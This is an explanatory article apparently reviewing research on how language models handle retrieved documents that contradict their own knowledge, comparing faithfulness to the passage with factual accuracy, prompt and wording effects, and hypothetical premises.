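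But a warning can't supply knowledge that a model lacks. On the newest 902 questions, o4-mini still gave the planted answer 75.2% of the time under Adversarial-Aware.

### When the prompt matters more than the model

On the older FutureBench questions, changing the prompt affected the rate of false answers more than any change of model would have under Baseline, but only for two of the five models. Under Baseline, the models' rates ranged from 33.9% to 82.1%, a gap of 48 points. Switching from Adversarial-Aware to Verify changed the rate by 62 points for o4-mini and 53 for GPT-5.1, but by only 23 to 34 for the other three models. Switching from Baseline to Verify changed o4-mini's rate by 53 points. On the newer events, that switch changed no model's rate by more than 14 points, while the models differed by up to 22.5 points under Baseline.

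The effects were even larger when Jeripity Venkata told models to ignore the document. When told to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer every time. Switching between the two instructions changed the rate of false answers by 88 to 94 percentage points for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, while no two models differed by more than 65 points under the same instruction. The effect of the instructions still depended on the model, since the change was only 49 points for Llama 4 Maverick and 29 for DeepSeek V3.

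In Jeripity Venkata's larger test, Claude's rate of false answers also depended on the order of the conversation, dropping from 99.1% to 85.1% when Claude had already stated its own answer in an earlier turn. Readers may therefore learn little about the models by comparing memorization ratios from two studies that used different prompts.

### Who said it, and how?

The wording of the evidence can have a similar effect. In 2023, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues turned each passage into a statement by a person called Bob and added "in Bob's opinion" to the question. They tested GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions passages with swapped answers, using only questions it could answer unaided. The opinion wording reduced the memorization ratio from 35.2% to 11.0%. Adding an instruction to read the passage and worked examples with swapped answers reduced it to 3.0%. The examples alone reduced it to 7.0%, a larger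 drop than the opinion wording alone produced.

One swapped passage replaced Lady Gaga with "Bosco" as the Super Bowl halftime performer. GPT-3.5 still answered Lady Gaga when asked who performed, but switched to Bosco when asked who performed in Bob's opinion. Lady Gaga did perform, but the second question asks what Bob said, so "Bosco" is both true and faithful to the passage. The lower ratio may therefore mean that the model understood the new question, without becoming more willing to trust a passage about the world.

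In the same study, larger models generally had lower memorization ratios on questions that each model could answer unaided. But they had higher ratios on all questions together, because they had memorized more answers.

Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, compared 19 ways of expressing a false belief, applying each to 3,462 facts for a total of almost 66,000 statements. They analyzed 16 open models with up to 30 billion parameters. After each statement, they asked the model whether the false claim was true and, separately, whether the real fact was true. A model counted as following the statement only if it answered yes to the false claim and no to the real fact. The researchers left out facts that the model couldn't confirm without the statement.

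| Followed more than average | Followed less than average |
|---|---|
| Talking as if to a child: "Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London" | Reported belief: "My brother believes the capital of France is London" |
| Command: "Remember that London is the capital of France" | Uncertainty: "The capital of France might be London" |
| Supposition: "Suppose London is the capital of France" | Counterfactual: "If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France" |
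| Citing an authority, formal language or an emotional appeal | Question: "Isn't London the capital of France?" |

Du and colleagues describe the wordings on the left as more persuasive, but several of the differences could instead reflect what the sentences mean. Neither the sentence about the brother nor the counterfactual claims that London is the capital, so a model that still answers Paris hasn't rejected any evidence. "Suppose", however, signals that the model should answer within an imagined situation.

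Attributing a claim to someone made models follow it more when the question asked for that person's opinion, and less when it asked about the world. A tester who puts "according to one source" before a swapped passage should therefore decide whether the question is about what the source claims or about what is true.

Larger Llama and Gemma models followed the false statements less often, while instruction-tuned Qwen models changed little with size. The statements were short template sentences, and the models are much smaller than the leading ones, so the ranking of wordings may not carry over to long documents or stronger systems.

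### Where each standard is useful

Faithfulness suits tasks where the document defines the right answer, such as extracting the terms of a contract or reporting what a witness said. It is also useful when the evidence is newer than the model's training data. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a passage stating that Elon Musk was Twitter's CEO, and it answered Jack Dorsey, who had held the job when its training data ended. The faithful answer, Musk, was also the accurate one. A model often can't distinguish a swapped fact from a recent change. This is a good reason to follow a passage that names a new CEO, but a much weaker reason to follow one that places Warsaw in Chile.

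Researchers have also trained models to be faithful to the passage they are given. Bi and colleagues labelled answers based on real-world facts "stubborn" and trained models to avoid them when the passage contradicted them. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) describes training with false evidence so that models can't succeed by relying only on what they have already learned. Such training makes sense if the documents are reliable, an assumption that Zhou, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge making. If the documents contain errors, the training could make answers less accurate.

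Factual accuracy is a suitable standard for open questions, where a person wants the truth and the system has chosen the documents. *Don't Pick a Winner* describes how, in May 2024, a search engine's answers recommended adding glue to pizza sauce and eating a rock a day. Both answers were faithful to pages the search engine had found, a forum joke and a satirical article. Sun and colleagues describe a model that repeated a passage recommending sandpaper and motor oil for toothache, an answer that a faithfulness test would score as fully correct.

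*Don't Pick a Winner* argues that no fixed rule is best everywhere. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention earns nothing. If π is the share of questions for which the evidence is right, a system that uses a fixed rule has the expected score

S(π) = π · S(right evidence) + (1 − π) · S(wrong evidence)

A system that always follows the evidence, and reads it perfectly, scores 2π − 1. A system that always answers from memory and is right 60% of the time scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, regardless of the evidence. The two scores are equal at π = 0.6, so following the evidence is better only when π is above 0.6. A system that knows π can choose the better strategy, and it can do better still if it can also estimate which source is right on each question.

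The researchers tested this on knowledge graphs from GRACE, scoring the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, methods that followed the graph or left the choice to the model scored 64 to 72 when the graph was right and −57 to −74 when the triples leading to the answer were wrong. A system with an adjustable π beat the best existing method by up to 26 points, but only after the researchers set π to the true share. Someone running a real system would have to estimate π, perhaps by checking a sample of documents.

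#### Telling the user about the conflict

A model can partly satisfy both standards by giving its answer and mentioning that the evidence contradicts it. Luo and colleagues argue that a model should tell the user about the conflict as well as choose between the sources. In their writing tasks, GPT-5.4 usually did the task and corrected the false claim more often than the other models, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often. None of the five models became consistently more careful where the researchers thought caution mattered most. The models also flagged plausible falsehoods least often, so users would often get no warning about the errors they were least likely to catch themselves.

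Asking for an explanation doesn't always help. Lai and Huang took 31 newer questions on which o4-mini had dropped a correct answer under Verify. They asked it to state what it knew, compare that with the passage and then answer. It gave the false answer 27 times, and its responses neither mentioned its earlier answer nor flagged a conflict.

### Making the premise openly fictional

A tester can avoid choosing between the two standards by making the premise hypothetical, as Yamin and colleagues did with Paris. If the question is "Suppose Warsaw were in Chile. In which country would Marie Curie's birthplace be?", Chile is the right answer under both standards. Fictitious documents have a similar effect, and Tighidet and colleagues note that researchers use them partly to force models to rely on the evidence.

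But this tests a different ability: reasoning inside an imagined situation, where the word "suppose" signals that the model shouldn't object to the premise. False documents in real use don't come with such a label. A model could handle every supposition perfectly and still accept the page about glue on pizza, or it could reject that page and do badly on suppositions.

Suppositions also create their own problem, because the tester has to decide which other facts stay the same. If Warsaw were in Chile, Curie's Polish parents might never have lived there, and an answer that points this out is reasonable. The tester can avoid this problem by stating that she was still born in Warsaw.

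Asking the question both ways, with the false triple as a supposition and as a plain fact, is more informative. If a model answers Chile to the supposition but Poland to the plain fact, it can evidently use the triple, and it probably answered Poland in the second case because it treated the triple as false. If it answers Poland both times, even when told to accept the premise, recall becomes a much more likely explanation.
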